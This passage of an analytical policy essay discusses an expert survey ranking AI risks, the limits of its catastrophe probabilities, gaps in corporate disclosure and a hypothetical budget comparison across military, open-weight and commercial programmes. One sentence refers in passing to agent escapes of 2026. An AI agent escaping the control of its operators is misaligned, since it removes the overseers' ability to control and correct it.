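| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 9 points |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 7 points |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | 10 points |

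Ranking these risks by how much risk remains after mitigation gives a different order from ranking them by how much mitigation helps. Competitive dynamics, the race between developers, ranks last by remaining risk but ties for first by reduction, while power centralisation ranks near the top by remaining risk and last by reduction. A government that wants the largest reduction from ordinary measures might therefore start with competitive dynamics. A government looking for dangers that ordinary measures won't fix would rank power centralisation much higher, and might consider larger changes, such as stricter competition policy. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, quotes an expert who called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

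The reductions are only weak evidence of tractability, though. Saeri and colleagues point out that mitigation may already be under way for some risks, and that a higher starting figure has more room to fall. They also deliberately kept the description of mitigation short, so one expert may have imagined strict laws and another a few voluntary standards. The study did not ask about costs either, and a nine-point reduction for $1 billion would be much better value than a ten-point reduction for $100 billion.

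The order under business as usual is also uncertain, because the intervals for all four risks overlap. The top five risks have average severity scores between 3.44 and 3.49 on the study's five-point scale. The results are better evidence for a leading group than for any order within it.

In a separate question, all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5% and large-scale disinformation and surveillance with 22.1%. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked twentieth by severity. This may be because the severity scale leaves out something experts care about, or because people worry more about risks outside their own field.

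### How far to trust the percentages

The risks are not independent, and the researchers warned against combining their probabilities, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85%, but only if the risks were independent. A pathogen designed with AI, for instance, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so adding these figures would count the same disaster twice.

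The experts may also be more worried than their colleagues, since people who fear AI have more reason to answer a long survey about its risks. About 79% of the experts were from North America or Europe, and only nine reported working for a frontier AI company. In earlier forecasting research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say their results are broadly within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms, but this is limited reassurance because 20% and 2% are also an order of magnitude apart.

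A more serious problem is that the definition of a catastrophe treats a million deaths and a $100 billion loss as the same level of harm. We can compare them using the value of a statistical life, which governments use to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department has since updated, puts it at $14.2 million in 2025 prices. At that value, a million deaths are equivalent to $14.2 trillion, or 142 times the financial threshold, and a $100 billion loss is equivalent to about 7,000 deaths.

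A 21% chance of catastrophe could therefore mean an expected harm of $21 billion or of about $3 trillion, depending on which threshold an expert had in mind. The American figure is high by world standards, but even at a tenth of it, a million deaths would be 14 times as bad as the financial loss. So the percentages can't be used to rank the risks by expected harm. If experts thought of deaths when rating weapons and of money when rating power centralisation, 21% and 18% are hardly comparable.

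The financial threshold is also fairly easy to reach. One expert noted that a year of unemployment for a million software engineers who earn $100,000 a year would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole was flourishing. Others treated $100 billion over five years as $20 billion a year, and wrote that AI-enabled fraud and cyberattacks already exceed that annual amount.

An average can hide such differences in interpretation. A mean of 21% might come from experts who all put the chance at about 21%, or from 15% who are certain the threshold will be passed and 85% who put the chance at 7%. These last two groups would want very different policies. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers can check how the answers are spread.

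A reader of *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, a forum post announcing the study, asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered all causes and not just AI. The reader suggested that if they wouldn't, AI may have become associated with risks that existed anyway. This is a fair objection for fraud and cyberattacks, which were already expensive before AI. An expert who counts every loss from an attack that involved AI is not estimating how much risk AI adds.

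### Why the study doesn't rank the three categories

The high rating for weapons and cyberattacks doesn't necessarily mean that military AI should come first. As Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, that risk includes both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone person who misuses an off-the-shelf tool. The tool could be an open-weight model or a hosted one. A government therefore can't use the rating to decide whether to restrain its army, restrict the release of weights or make companies watch their customers more closely.

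The experts also rated national security, which the study defines as the armed forces, as one of the sectors most vulnerable to AI risks. This rating covers harm from AI to the armed forces, and the study does not rate the harm they could do with it.

No known survey ranks the three categories against one another. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) observed that earlier surveys tended to focus on specific challenges, such as lethal autonomous weapons. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* reports that 75 of the 135 researchers who received it responded, dividing probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. War and misuse were separate scenarios, which comes fairly close to separating military from private use. But the median answers for the five scenarios ranged only from 10% to 12.5%, and individual answers varied widely.

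O'Donovan and colleagues asked about military, open-source and private-sector AI, but did not ask how dangerous each one is. Their respondents were much less enthusiastic about government funding for military AI than for AI in healthcare or education. Most wanted advanced models to be open source, though the survey did not define the term, and a majority thought industry had too large a role in setting research priorities. A respondent could hold all these views and still consider open models the most dangerous.

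Answers to an open-ended question about respondents' single greatest worry don't settle the matter either. Malicious use came first with about 11% of answers, while existential risk accounted for 3%. One answer classed as malicious use listed "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations", which covers at least two, and perhaps all three, of the categories. The answers also predate the agent escapes of 2026 and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, so researchers might answer differently now.

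A better survey would compare different sources of the same hazard. For example, it could ask how likely a cyberattack that kills at least 100 people is to come from an army, a criminal with a downloaded model, a customer of a hosted model, or a company's own AI agent.

### Severe risks that few documents cover

The Delphi ratings are more useful for finding gaps in policy. Power centralisation is among the study's five most severe risks, but it is one of the five covered by the fewest documents in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's map of governance texts. Environmental harm is another of those five, and the experts gave it a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe even after mitigation. The two projects can be compared fairly directly because they use the same list of 24 risks, although any flaw in how the list divides the risks affects both.

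These are good candidates for neglected risks, but the evidence is only moderate, because a collection of AI documents would miss laws that limit a risk without mentioning AI. For example, competition law can limit an AI company's power, and environmental law can limit a data centre's emissions.

Large companies also say little about the risks that experts rate highest. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Of the top 100, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Almost none of the 200 mentioned power centralisation, competitive dynamics or dangerous capabilities. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, although experts consider these developers highly responsible for most AI risks.

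Companies leave some AI risks out of their annual reports because these reports are mainly meant to warn investors about dangers to the company, and a company's own market power is seldom one of them. The sample also leaves out several leading developers that were not listed on a stock exchange, including some that write a great deal about misalignment. And whether a company mentions a risk doesn't show whether it is managing that risk. Still, disclosure rules can change behaviour. After Britain required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers.

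### One budget and three programmes

A hypothetical funding decision shows how much the ranking of risks depends on the criterion. A government has $20 million, enough to run one of three programmes for five years. The country has no nuclear weapons, but its army is fighting abroad in a coalition and uses software that proposes targets.

The military programme would pay specialists to re-check those targets before each strike. The open-weight programme would set up a laboratory to test newly released models and warn hospitals and water companies about the attacks those models make possible. The commercial programme would hire inspectors to test chatbots that give medical advice.

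| | Military | Open-weight | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths over five years without the programme | 600 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Expected deaths the programme would prevent | 120 | 100 | 200 |
| Deaths in the worst case | 2,000 | 200,000 | 1,500 |
| Share of the estimate that documented cases support | 90% | 10% | 50% |

The 1,000 deaths in the open-weight column come from a 0.5% chance of an attack that kills 200,000 people, and the laboratory would lower that chance by a tenth.

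The open-weight programme ranks first by expected harm, because it addresses the largest problem, but last by harm averted per dollar. The commercial programme ranks first by that second criterion, at $100,000 per death prevented, compared with about $167,000 for the military programme and $200,000 for the laboratory. A government that follows the precautionary rule would again choose the laboratory, because an attack that kills 200,000 people is by far the worst outcome in the table.

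The military programme ranks first by the other three criteria. If the government counts only the share of each benefit that documented cases support, the military programme prevents 108 deaths, the commercial one 100 and the laboratory 10. The military programme also ranks first by responsibility, because nobody else can check this army's targets, whereas a law could make chatbot companies pay for their own inspections. If the government gives double weight to foreign civilians, who can't vote in its elections, the 120 deaths the military programme prevents count as 240.

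Some of these rankings could easily change. If the laboratory could lower the chance of an attack by a quarter instead of a tenth, it would prevent 250 expected deaths and also rank first by harm averted per dollar. If documented cases supported 55% of the commercial estimate instead of 50%, the commercial programme would rank first by strength of evidence. The officials might do well to spend a little on better estimates before arguing about the criteria.

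The officials might also ask whether they have to choose only one programme. Suppose that half the money achieves three-quarters of a programme's effect, because staff deal with the worst cases first. With $10 million each, the commercial and military programmes would prevent 150 and 90 deaths. The total of 240 is more than any one programme could prevent with the full $20 million. At the American value of a statistical life, even the laboratory programme's 100 prevented deaths are worth $1.42 billion, or 71 times its cost. On these numbers, the officials should ask for $60 million and run all three.
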